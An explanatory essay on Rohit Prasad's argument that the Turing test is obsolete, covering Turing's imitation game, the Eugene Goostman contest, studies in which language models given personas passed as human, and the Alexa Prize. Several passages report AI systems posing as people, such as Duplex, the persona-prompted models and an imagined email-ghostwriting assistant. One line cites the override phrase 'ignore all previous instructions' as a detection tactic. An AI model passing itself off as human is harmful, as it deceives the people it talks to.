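# Rohit Prasad's argument that the Turing test is obsolete

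## What did Rohit Prasad's article claim, and what was it answering?

In late December 2020 the business magazine Fast Company published "The Turing Test is obsolete. It's time to build a new barometer for AI," an article by Rohit Prasad, then vice president and head scientist of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In a Turing test, a judge converses by text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Prasad argued that passing for human is the wrong goal for AI. He wanted researchers to judge AI systems by how useful they are in everyday life and how well they generalize, meaning how well they handle tasks and situations beyond those their developers specifically built or trained them for.

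Prasad wrote the article in 2020. By 30 December that year, readers of the technology news site Slashdot were already arguing over a long extract in a thread titled *VP and Head Scientist of Alexa at Amazon*. Some later accounts date the article to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a reader who trusts them will think it was a comment on that kind of chatbot.

Prasad's background is in speech recognition. He spent about 14 years at the research company Raytheon BBN Technologies before Amazon recruited him in 2013 as director of machine learning, according to Illinois Tech Magazine's *Alexa, Challenge Me*. After working on Alexa, he took charge of Amazon's group for artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks) in 2023 and led work on the company's Nova models, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston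 Dynamics CEO* (2026). Amazon announced his departure in December 2025. He became chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics on 7 October 2026, as Reuters reported in *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026).

### The game in Turing's paper

The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). The paper opens with the question "Can machines think?" A direct answer would need definitions of "machine" and "think". Turing thought it absurd to take them from ordinary usage, because an opinion poll could then settle the question. He replaced the question with a game, which he called the imitation game.

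The game has three players. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They type their replies so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Later in the paper, he restated the game with a man in the woman's place. Most later versions ignore the players' sex and have a judge, a human and a machine.

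Turing also had the players type because he wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, so that a machine would lose nothing by having no skin or face. He allowed questions on almost any intellectual subject, and his examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and a chess endgame problem. A machine would need much more than stock evasions to sustain his longer sample conversation, in which the interrogator questions the player about a line of its own poem. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the player replies that it would not scan. When the interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, the player objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

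Turing also considered running the experiment at once, with several interrogators and a tally of their verdicts. He decided against it because he was asking whether any imaginable computer could do well, and the machines of 1950 had no bearing on that. In Fast Company, Prasad acknowledged that Turing had proposed a thought experiment, before anyone had sold a commercial computer, and had not meant it as a test of useful AI. That is a fair reading of most of the paper, but Turing also attached a number and a date to his thought experiment, and these remained influential long afterward.

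### How a forecast became a pass mark

Turing believed that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He assumed the machines would store about a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes), roughly 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the computer then working at Manchester. He called this a belief and added that conjectures do no harm as long as readers can tell them from proved facts.

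The interrogator has to say which of two players is the machine, so being right at most 70% of the time means being wrong at least 30% of the time. A machine that only just fulfilled the forecast would still be identified in most of its games. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time. If 100% correct means that the machine is always identified and 50% means that nobody can tell, then 70% is three-fifths of the way from the first to the second.

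Turing also didn't use 30% as the standard when he introduced the machine. He compared two error rates, one for the game with a machine and one for the game between a man and a woman. If interrogators confused the man and the woman in 40% of games, the machine would have to produce errors in 40% of games too, and 30% would fall short. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that Turing made a prediction about fooling people 30% of the time but never made that number the condition for passing.

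Aaronson was responding to a contest that the University of Reading staged at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations with humans and with machines, and a program would pass if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time, according to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014). The winner, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of the 30 judges, or 33%, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The next day, the organisers declared in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed the test for the first time.

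The chatbot convinced ten of the 30 judges, the minimum needed to pass, since nine would have been exactly 30% and the rule required more than that. With so few judges, the result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to about 53%. Two years earlier, the same chatbot had convinced 29% of the judges at a contest at Bletchley Park. That fell short under the Reading rule, though the two results are statistically much the same. Other programs had already passed 30% under looser conditions. At an Indian festival in 2011, a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59% of 1,334 votes, most of them from the audience.

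Goostman's character helped it considerably in passing as human. A boy of 13 who writes in a second language can make grammatical mistakes, or not know things, without arousing much suspicion, and the programmers chose the age for that reason. When Aaronson asked the chatbot whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, it put off answering and asked where he was from. It said a camel has somewhere between two and four legs. These replies are a different sort of performance from the exchange about the summer's day, but an untrained judge may not be able to tell the difference in five minutes.

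Specialists objected within days. Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, disputed in several interviews that Goostman had passed. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard-hosted blog, argued that Turing meant a machine whose verbal behaviour nobody could distinguish from a person's, and that Goostman was about as poor at this as many other chatbots. The objections were sound, but they reached fewer people than the headline. For much of the public, passing the Turing test had come to mean fooling enough people for a few minutes.

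Prasad was answering this popular version of the test at least as much as Turing's 1950 paper. His complaint about an "emphasis on tricking humans" fits the Reading contest very well. It fits Turing's paper less well, though it isn't unfair, because the machine takes the place of a player whose job is to mislead the interrogator. One Slashdot reader thought the test was meant to determine whether a machine had become a thinking thing, while Prasad seemed to treat it as a measure of how cleverly engineers can deceive, and said one of the two had misunderstood it. The paper gives some support to both readings. Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which counts against the reader's view, but he offered the game as a replacement for that question, which counts against Prasad's.

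### Alexa in 2020

Prasad wrote the article because business leaders and journalists kept asking him when Alexa would pass the Turing test. The question was awkward for the chief scientist of a consumer product, because in 2020 Alexa was not going to pass soon and Amazon was not trying to make it pass.

Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 as the voice of the Echo, a tabletop speaker that can pick out someone's words from across a room. The Echo was an ambient device, one that sits in the surroundings and responds or acts when needed. It listened for a wake word. Software then turned the request that followed into text, matched the text to one of the actions that Amazon or an outside developer had provided, and carried it out or spoke a reply. This worked well for music, timers, lights and the weather, but badly for anything like a conversation, because the software couldn't handle a request that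 matched no action.

By early 2019 Amazon had sold more than 100 million Echo products, and Prasad was publicly asking why Alexa was not smarter. MIT Technology Review's *Alexa needs a robot body to escape the confines of today’s AI* (2019) reported this from a conference where he described the technology and its intellectual limits. Users had noticed the limits too. A Slashdot reader who used Alexa almost daily as a kitchen timer asked it one day to start a stopwatch, and got a web search for the word "stopwatch". This is one anecdote from a hostile thread, but such failures are to be expected from a system that sorts requests into ready-made actions. Although people think of a timer and a stopwatch as closely related, they were separate features in Alexa, and somebody had to build each one.

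In a profile published by Amazon, Prasad traced his ambition to the talking computer in *Star Trek*, which knows everything and does what the crew ask. The crew don't mistake it for a person, and it would be no more useful if they did. The machine Prasad wanted to build was likewise never meant to pass for human, as Turing's test requires.

### The argument in outline

The article starts from the question about Alexa and argues that the goal behind it does not help the scientists who build AI, for reasons that include the test's restriction to text and the dangers of deception. Prasad writes that people who use AI in their phones, cars and homes care about whether it is useful, seamless and transparent, and hardly at all about whether they could confuse it with a person. He argues that new measures should follow from what these people want, and says that the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition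 for university teams, had begun to measure AI this way.

Prasad described the AI worth measuring as having common sense, command of language and self-supervision (the ability to learn from raw data without labels written by people). It would combine these human-like attributes with the strengths of a machine, such as fast search, reliable recall and the ability to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. It would learn many kinds of task and adapt to new situations "far beyond what a regular person can do". He also asked that such systems augment human intelligence and improve daily life equitably and inclusively.

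The first comment on Slashdot was that Alexa would fail a Turing test and that Amazon should show something much better before it redefined the standard. Prasad did have a commercial interest in the change, because his standard would give credit for tasks that Amazon's device could already do, such as switching off the lights. But that interest could explain only half of his proposal. The Alexa of 2020 would have scored well on usefulness in simple tasks, but on adapting to new situations it would have done about as badly as in Turing's game. If Prasad had only wanted a test that his product could pass, he could have left out generalization.

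The harder difficulty is that "obsolete" covers two claims. The first is that engineers should not aim to build machines that pass for human. The second is that a machine passing for human would be little evidence of progress in AI. Several Slashdot readers accepted the first claim but rejected the second. They agreed that much useful software doesn't need to pass the test, but denied that this made the test a worse measure of intelligence. Prasad's evidence about what customers want from a voice assistant bears directly on the first claim, but bears on the second only if usefulness to customers is a sound measure of progress in AI.

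## Is passing for human a poor goal for AI research?

Few AI researchers were trying to build a machine that passes for human when Prasad advised against it. Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford had written in 1995 that passing the Turing test was not a sensible goal for the field. After Eugene Goostman's win, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus helped organise a conference of experts, and told Nautilus that everyone in the room thought the test "a poor goal for artificial intelligence". Paul Barba, who works in the AI industry and defended the test against Prasad in Data Science Central's *Not Everything Needs to be “AI”*, conceded that most researchers weren't trying to pass it. The dispute was instead over whether passing the test would be good evidence of progress in AI. Most of Prasad's four objections to the test are less relevant to that question than he supposed.

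### Hiding what a machine does well

Prasad objected that a machine has to hide some of its best abilities to pass. In the extract on Slashdot, his examples were questions about the cube root of 3,434,756 and the distance from Seattle to Boston. A computer can answer both immediately, but a person usually can't, so a machine trying to pass would have to pause first. Prasad thought this was a poor use of its skills.

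Turing had already written such a pause into his paper. In his sample dialogue, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Forgetting to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds gives exactly Turing's figure. He didn't point out the error, and it may be a misprint, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to avoid being identified by its accuracy. He added that a faulty machine might be exposed by making the wrong sort of mistake. Prasad was therefore right about what the game demands, but Turing had already recognized and accepted that demand.

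Barba replied that no chatbot had yet got far enough for this to matter. Chatbots failed the test because their makers could reproduce only some aspects of intelligence, not because they were too clever. A judge could catch Goostman without asking for a cube root, since it couldn't say how many legs a camel has. Barba also suspected that if playing down to human level ever became the main obstacle, a machine would manage it easily, just as he could avoid eight-syllable words when asked to talk like his five-year-old son. This was a guess in early 2021, because no machine was good enough to test it.

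### Sensors and light switches

Prasad also complained that the test covers only text and ignores the growing ability of AI systems to hear and see. This mattered to Amazon because people used the Echo by talking to it.

Turing deliberately left bodies out of the game, but he thought the senses could help in building an intelligent machine. At the end of the paper, he suggested giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try this as well as starting from abstract activities such as chess. He also cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow. How a machine learns is separate from how it is examined, so a typed examination can test knowledge that the machine gained through a camera.

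Typed questions can sometimes reveal that a machine lacks a body. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test among rock climbers in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about the physical experience of climbing. Researchers can also extend the test beyond conversation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, including colour estimation and object detection. Human and AI judges tried to tell the people and the AI systems apart in 72,191 tests. Prasad's complaint about text is fair when applied to the usual format, but a different format can address it.

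Prasad also pointed out that someone who asks an assistant to turn off the garage lights wants the lights off and perhaps a brief "done", not a dialogue. Barba wondered whether sending an electrical signal to a light socket is intelligence at all, and said that people needn't call every useful tool AI. He was right about the switch, but he didn't address the harder job of turning a voice in a noisy house into the correct command. Prasad's example doesn't show that conversation is a bad way to test a machine's intelligence. A test can use tasks that people wouldn't otherwise ask for, as music examinations do with scales.

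### Deception

Prasad's most serious objection concerned deception. He argued that people want to know when they are talking to an AI, even in a long conversation or when it reads their child a story, and that machines posing as people are dangerous. He had criticized the test on similar grounds years earlier, telling the journalist Steven Levy soon after Amazon announced the Alexa Prize that it "comes down to human gullibility", according to Afflictor's *What Are People Going To Be Talking About In These 20-Minute Conversations*.

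Levy returned to the subject in a 2021 WIRED column that cited Google Duplex among other examples. In a 2018 demonstration by Google, Duplex phoned businesses and made bookings in a voice that said "um" and "mm-hmm". The people who answered seemed not to know they were talking to software, and after an outcry Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Prasad wanted bots to be open about what they are, but he accepted that they might pick up human habits of speech. Levy worried that openness would not be enough, because people also bond with machines they know are machines.

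Levy's worry is a bigger problem for Prasad than for Turing. If the harm comes from attachment, an assistant that says it is a machine can still cause it, and a pleasant voice that someone has heard in their kitchen for years seems more likely to do so than a stranger in a five-minute test. The interrogator in a Turing test has also agreed to the deception and knows that one of the two players is a machine, whereas the people Duplex phoned had not agreed to anything. Prasad's argument is stronger if the test becomes a target, since engineers who are rewarded for fooling interrogators will get better at fooling everyone else. That is a reason not to train machines for the test, but researchers could still use it to find out how well they would do.

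### Questions without a script

Barba defended the test mainly on the ground that the interrogator can ask anything. He compared a clearly defined test to a requirements document, because engineers then build software that meets it and does little else. People regarded chess as clear evidence of intelligence until simple tree search (working through possible moves and replies) proved enough to play at grandmaster level. He wrote that engineers can build "a façade of competence" for any single task. An interrogator who can change the subject is more likely to find what the software cannot do.

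The technology site ExtremeTech made a similar point within days of Prasad's article. It quoted Turing's dialogue about the sonnet and argued that the abilities it shows, such as handling follow-up questions and conveying nuance, were more relevant to improving Alexa than Prasad allowed. The dialogue also gets harder after the player objects to being compared to a winter's day. The interrogator asks whether Dickens's Mr Pickwick reminds the player of Christmas, then remarks that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The player answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. To get this far, a machine would need to know about metre, Dickens and flattery, and it couldn't predict which would come up.

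Turing wrote this exchange as a reply to Professor Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing called the exchange a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether someone understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He described it as the imitation game without one player, the hidden human. A machine taking such an examination does not have to pass for human. It could do sums instantly and admit to being a machine, and the examiner could still question it about its sonnet for an hour. Prasad's complaints about pauses and deception are therefore objections to imitation, and someone who accepts both can still test machines with open-ended questions.

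Turing also didn't claim that a machine must pass to count as intelligent, only that passing is a sufficient sign of intelligence. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can nevertheless play the game well.

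Prasad's examples of fast arithmetic and lights that respond to commands show that a machine can be capable or useful without passing, as Turing had conceded. They also show that passing is a poor goal, because researchers who worked only toward it would have no reason to develop abilities that people lack. But they don't show whether a machine that did pass would be intelligent. To show that passing is weak evidence of intelligence, Prasad needed a machine that passed but was otherwise unimpressive. Goostman was the obvious candidate in 2020, and defenders of the test could reply that it hadn't really passed.

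### Language models take the test

That reply became harder to make after *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported results from a much better experiment. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and had to say which was the person after at most five minutes. The median game lasted eight messages and 4.2 minutes. As in Turing's game, an interrogator who guessed at random would have a 50% chance of being right.

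The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen also included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and information about the game. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, follows internet culture and doesn't know much about the world.

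| System | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three-quarters of games with the persona, but in just over a third without it.

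This strongly supports Prasad's objection about hidden strengths. GPT-4.5 did better when it played someone less knowledgeable than itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won because they made mistakes as a person would. Interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a player to be human for not knowing something. The researchers also added pauses like those Prasad had complained about, delaying each AI message according to its length and the length of the message before it. The delays applied with and without the persona, so they can't explain why GPT-4.5 did better with it.

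Barba was right too, at least about capable machines. GPT-4.5 could lower its performance to human level once someone told it how. His explanation of why machines fail fits Goostman but not GPT-4.5 without the persona, which lost to the students' real classmates even though it had all the abilities it later won with. He might answer that it still lacked the ability to work out for itself what would seem human, and Bergen has said much the same about these models. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hiding knowledge, because the persona changed the model's personality and style too.

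### The dispute over the result

Marcus argued in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the bar was artificially low, because fooling ordinary people for a few minutes is much easier than fooling a trained judge for hours. He compared the persona to Goostman's Ukrainian boy and repeated his complaint that the test measures human gullibility. He also wrote that ChatGPT without the persona had lost to ELIZA. GPT-4o did, by only two percentage points, but GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 13 points above ELIZA. That 13-point difference wasn't statistically significant in either group of participants.

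Longer games partly answer the complaint about time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added 396 15-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific. Interrogators chose GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, both with the persona, and ELIZA in 17%. Tripling the time was not enough for interrogators to identify the language models reliably, but these interrogators were still untrained. People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots often, did no better than others. Those who typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions" did best in the shorter games. Few people tried these tactics, and judges might be trained to use them.

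Jones and Bergen answer that the persona's superficial tricks can't fully explain the machine's success, because the interrogator compares it with a real person in every game. To win more than half of its games, the machine has to seem more human than most of the people it is compared with. Goostman never came close to that standard. But nobody had told the real people to play a character, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also posed as introverted 19-year-olds.

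Gullibility only partly explains the interrogators' mistakes. Many of those who took ELIZA for a human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They expected an AI to behave like a modern chatbot, and a program from the 1960s didn't. The questioning also had little in common with Turing's viva voce. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence. For short games with untrained interrogators, this largely supports Prasad's argument, because a machine can pass with its intelligence mostly unexamined. It is weaker evidence against the long and demanding examination that Turing's sonnet dialogue illustrates, because hardly anyone in these experiments attempted one.

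Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (November 2026) tested a harder version of the game in *Who are you?*, in which a machine tries to pass for a particular person among people who know them. They gave a language model ten years of one author's private messages and had it chat with 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. The conversations lasted up to ten minutes and had set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred questions that only the real author could answer. Interrogators chose the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20.

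Neither result differs significantly from chance, but there were too few rounds to conclude that the friends couldn't tell. The 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from about 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing or recognising the author four times out of five. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from someone they knew. Current methods did far better at fooling strangers than at fooling these acquaintances.

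One use that Wellyanto and colleagues imagine for such a system is an assistant that answers its owner's email in the owner's style without the recipients knowing. Prasad assumed that people want AI to be both useful and transparent, but this assistant is useful to its owner partly because it isn't transparent to the recipients.

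## What would Prasad measure instead, and how did the Alexa Prize do it?

Prasad wanted AI to combine human-like attributes such as common sense, language and self-supervision with a machine's speed, recall and ability to complete tasks. A program can learn by self-supervision, for example, by predicting the next word of a text and checking its guess against the actual word. Common sense is harder to define, but people easily notice when a program lacks it. Clark (2021), in *Emory team makes finals in Amazon’s Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence*, points out that a sensible reply to someone who has just bought a carton of milk would be very strange if the person had bought a house.

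These attributes don't all suit the same kind of test. A user can tell from a few bad replies that an assistant lacks common sense. But self-supervision is a way of building a system, so nobody can tell from the assistant's replies whether it learned that way.

Prasad said researchers can measure progress by splitting a challenge into component tasks and scoring each one, or by running a large challenge in the real world. Amazon did both with conversation. Its engineers scored components such as the software that identifies the topic of a remark. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that this software's accuracy rose from 67% to 79% between the 2020 and 2021 contests. These scores are precise and easy to compare. But a program can identify the topic correctly and still have nothing interesting to say about it, so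 Amazon also set up a contest that tested whole conversations.

### How the contest worked

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016 and asked university teams to build socialbots, programs that hold open-ended conversations with people who know they are talking to a machine. Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018), including Prasad, explain in their paper *Alexa Prize* why Amazon didn't use a Turing test. A bot that only has to sound plausible can avoid difficult subjects, and they thought a judge should assess the conversation instead of trying to identify the machine.

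An Alexa user started a conversation by saying "Alexa, let's chat." Alexa picked one of the competing bots at random, and the bot introduced itself as an Alexa Prize socialbot without naming its university. Amazon's software turned the user's speech into text, the students' software composed a reply, and Amazon's software read it aloud. The user could stop at any time. Alexa then asked the user to answer the question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" with one to five stars. The teams received the ratings and any spoken comments, and spent months revising their bots in response.

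In 2020, the three bots with the highest of these ratings qualified automatically for the final, and Amazon chose two more, partly for scientific merit, according to Hakkani-Tür's *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*.

The finals took place in private. According to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018), in the 2018 finals one person, whom Amazon called an interactor, talked to the bot while three judges listened. Each judge decided independently when the conversation was no longer coherent and engaging enough to continue. Once two of the three had signalled, the clock stopped and the judges gave their ratings, again from one to five stars.

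Every contest had a winner, but Amazon also set a fixed target, the "grand challenge," worth another $1 million to the winning team's university. A bot had to converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of at least 4. In later contests, Amazon specified that at least two-thirds of a bot's conversations in the final had to last that long. Average length could have been misleading, since a bot with conversations of 40, 10 and 10 minutes would average 20 minutes but reach 20 minutes only once.

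### Five contests, and a target nobody met

The 2017 results come from Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, the 2018 results from Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis* (2018), the 2020 results from Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020), the 2021 results from an interview Amazon published with the winners, and the 2023 results from Amazon Science.

| Final | Winning bot and university | Average rating in the final | Average duration in the final |
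|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s |
| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s |
| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.81 | – |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |
| 2023 | GauchoChat, University of California, Santa Barbara | – | – |

Emory's announcement gives no duration. Amazon Science's gives neither a rating nor a duration for GauchoChat, but it confirms that no team met the target in 2023 either. Emora came closest to the target rating, but it competed in 2020, when conversations were short. Conversations in the 2021 final averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds, more than double the 2020 average, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its SocialBot challenge to boost conversational AI*, so the 2020 average must have been under 6 minutes 21 seconds. In 2021 each of the three prize-winning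 teams managed a 20-minute conversation, which had happened only once in the first three contests, but the winner's rating was half a star lower than Emora's.

The ratings are also a poor guide to progress from one year to the next. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues describe in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* how Amazon kept the previous winner running and sent it a small share of the conversations, to allow for changes in its users. In 2021 this reference bot was Emora, and its user rating was 9.7% lower than at the end of the previous contest's semifinals. Hu and colleagues suspect that users had come to expect more, but they add that nobody had updated the bot's knowledge.

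Something similar happened in 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar. Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, report that bots driven by large language models could compete without any hand-written content for the first time. They also report lower ratings across the board than in 2021, and say public chatbots had raised expectations. The larger models' slower replies probably lowered ratings too, since users disliked waiting. Ratings like these can still rank bots that compete in the same month, but Prasad had asked for a barometer of AI's progress, and the ratings could fall while the technology improved.

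### Ordinary users and the final

In the interview with Amazon, Jakub Konrád, who led the Alquist team, said its bot had historically done better with ordinary Alexa customers than with the interactors in the final. The 2020 results fit his account. Alquist qualified on its user ratings but scored 3.14 in the final, just behind the 3.17 of Stanford University's Chirpy Cardinal, which had needed one of Amazon's two discretionary places. A gap that small could be luck, but Gunrock, which had also qualified on user ratings, finished outside the top three.

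Ordinary users choose to chat, pick the subject and leave when bored, which in 2018 was usually after little more than two minutes. Interactors talk to the same bot several times and have to keep going until the judges stop them. A bot that is charming for two minutes can therefore do well with the public and badly in the final, so its user rating is weak evidence of how well it can sustain a conversation, which is what Amazon wanted.

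People often rate the same conversation differently. Hu and colleagues asked outside evaluators to rate 930 conversations that users had already rated. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.207, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Users gave five stars to 311 of the conversations, and the evaluators gave five stars to 27. Hu and colleagues also found that more agreeable people gave higher ratings, so a rating depends partly on the rater's personality.

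Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise. In the 2017 contest, most of Amazon's other measures, such as the share of wrong or irrelevant replies, correlated with the bots' average user ratings at above 0.75. The average ratings were therefore a reasonable guide to which bots were better in that contest, even though any single rating meant little. But averaging does not help when users as a whole favor something other than conversational ability.

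### A bot full of anecdotes

Barba objected in his Data Science Central reply to Prasad that a scripted bot with plenty of anecdotes could score well on Amazon's measure, because people enjoy a good story and a program can recite one without intelligence.

User ratings depend on what users bring up as well as on what a bot can do, so they could put two bots in the wrong order. In an invented example, Bot A steers every conversation toward its polished anecdotes about films, pets and food. Bot B can follow whatever the user says, but its replies are slow and rather flat. Of 100 users, 80 are happy to hear about films, pets and food, and the other 20 want to discuss something else, such as a dispute with a landlord. Bot A averages 4.5 stars from the 80 and 2 stars from the 20. Its overall average is 4.0, the rating that Amazon's target requires, although it is useless on most subjects. Bot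 B averages 3.5 from everyone. If 40 of the 100 users had wanted to discuss something else, both bots would have averaged 3.5.

In the first contest, several teams added games and quizzes to their bots, and ratings and conversation lengths rose significantly among some users. According to Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, Amazon told the teams to remove the games and barred games from the final, because they were not really conversation and did not advance the research. This was sensible, but Amazon had to disregard its own measure to do it. The paper also reports that teams that focused on understanding language, and less on features such as personality quizzes and changes of topic, were not among users' favourites.

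The 20-minute requirement makes it somewhat harder for a bot to succeed with scripts. The original Emora worked rather like a flowchart, choosing a path through the conversation according to what the user said. Clark explains that such a system is good at small talk but becomes more likely to miss a nuance and lose track of the discussion as a conversation continues. Interactors who talk to a bot repeatedly may also hear the same anecdote twice. Alquist's record fits this explanation. Its scripted conversations had worked well with users for years, but in 2021 the team relied on them less and used more replies composed by a neural network, and Alquist won the final for the first time. This is only one team, and its winning bot still started from prepared scenarios.

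Emora's record is less reassuring. The flowchart bot earned the highest rating of any winner whose rating Amazon or the team published. In 2021 the Emory students kept it running for a time to collect good ratings while they built a replacement that could draw inferences, for example that a dog wagging its tail is happy. The replacement reached the final but finished outside the top three. The judges may have been right to place it there, because it depended heavily on hand-written rules and coped badly with remarks that the rules didn't cover. Barba's objection depends on the scripted bot being the less capable one, but for much of the contest's history scripts may have been the best way to hold a conversation.

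By 2023 Amazon no longer relied on one score and had added a separate prize for scientific innovation, which a panel awarded based on technical papers and presentations. Stanford won that prize, and Santa Barbara won the contest on user experience. The new prize let Amazon reward a promising method before users liked the result, but it required experts to examine how the bots worked, which Alexa users and Turing's interrogator would not do.

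### From small talk to recipes

The socialbot contest is also an odd example of the usefulness that Prasad called for. He had argued that someone who wants the garage lights off doesn't want a dialogue, yet his main example of a better measure was a 20-minute chat. Conversation can be useful in itself, and during the pandemic some users told the teams they were glad to have a socialbot to talk to. But it is hard to tell whether a conversation with no other purpose has succeeded. Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues had acknowledged that systems built for tasks are easier to evaluate, because researchers can check whether the task got done.

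Amazon started a contest of that kind in 2021, a few months after Prasad's article. In the TaskBot Challenge, university teams built assistants that helped people with tasks such as cooking from a recipe or finishing a do-it-yourself project. Users again gave ratings, but they were answering a different question, and Johnston and colleagues warn against comparing these ratings with the socialbots' scores. TaskBot is closer to what Prasad had in mind, since users want to complete a task rather than be entertained. But a high rating doesn't prove that the task went well, and users might credit a confident assistant for results that came from their own skill.

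### Did the yardstick suit Amazon?

Steven Levy, ExtremeTech and several readers on Slashdot suspected Prasad of choosing a measure that suited his employer. They had good reason, because Amazon ran the contest on its own devices, with its own customers, and benefited from it in ways unrelated to measuring AI. In the first year, for example, Amazon's engineers cut speech-recognition errors in open-ended conversation by nearly 40%, partly by training the software on what users had said to the socialbots.

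Prasad's interest in Alexa doesn't make his argument wrong, and the contest is little evidence that he was protecting the product. Amazon asked for 20 minutes of conversation, although its customers' median chat with a socialbot in 2018 lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds. A contest designed to flatter Alexa would have counted timers set and songs played. Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues wrote that they expected the goal to take many years. Amazon kept the target at 20 minutes and 4 stars through five contests, when a company that only wanted good publicity would have lowered it. Nobody met the target, and Amazon's own researchers reported in 2021 that the bots' performance had "deteriorated across the board."

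The suspicion is more justified about who could use the measure. Only university teams could enter, so Alexa was never evaluated this way, and neither were Google's and Apple's assistants. Only Amazon could run the Alexa Prize, because it depended on Amazon's customers and on judges Amazon chose, whereas anyone with two chat windows and a willing volunteer can run a Turing test on any chatbot they can reach.

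## Can usefulness in everyday tasks measure AI progress?

Prasad ended his article by predicting that the usefulness of AI services on ambient devices would be "a worthy test" for a decade or more. Alexa is the obvious product to test this way, since it was already in millions of homes.

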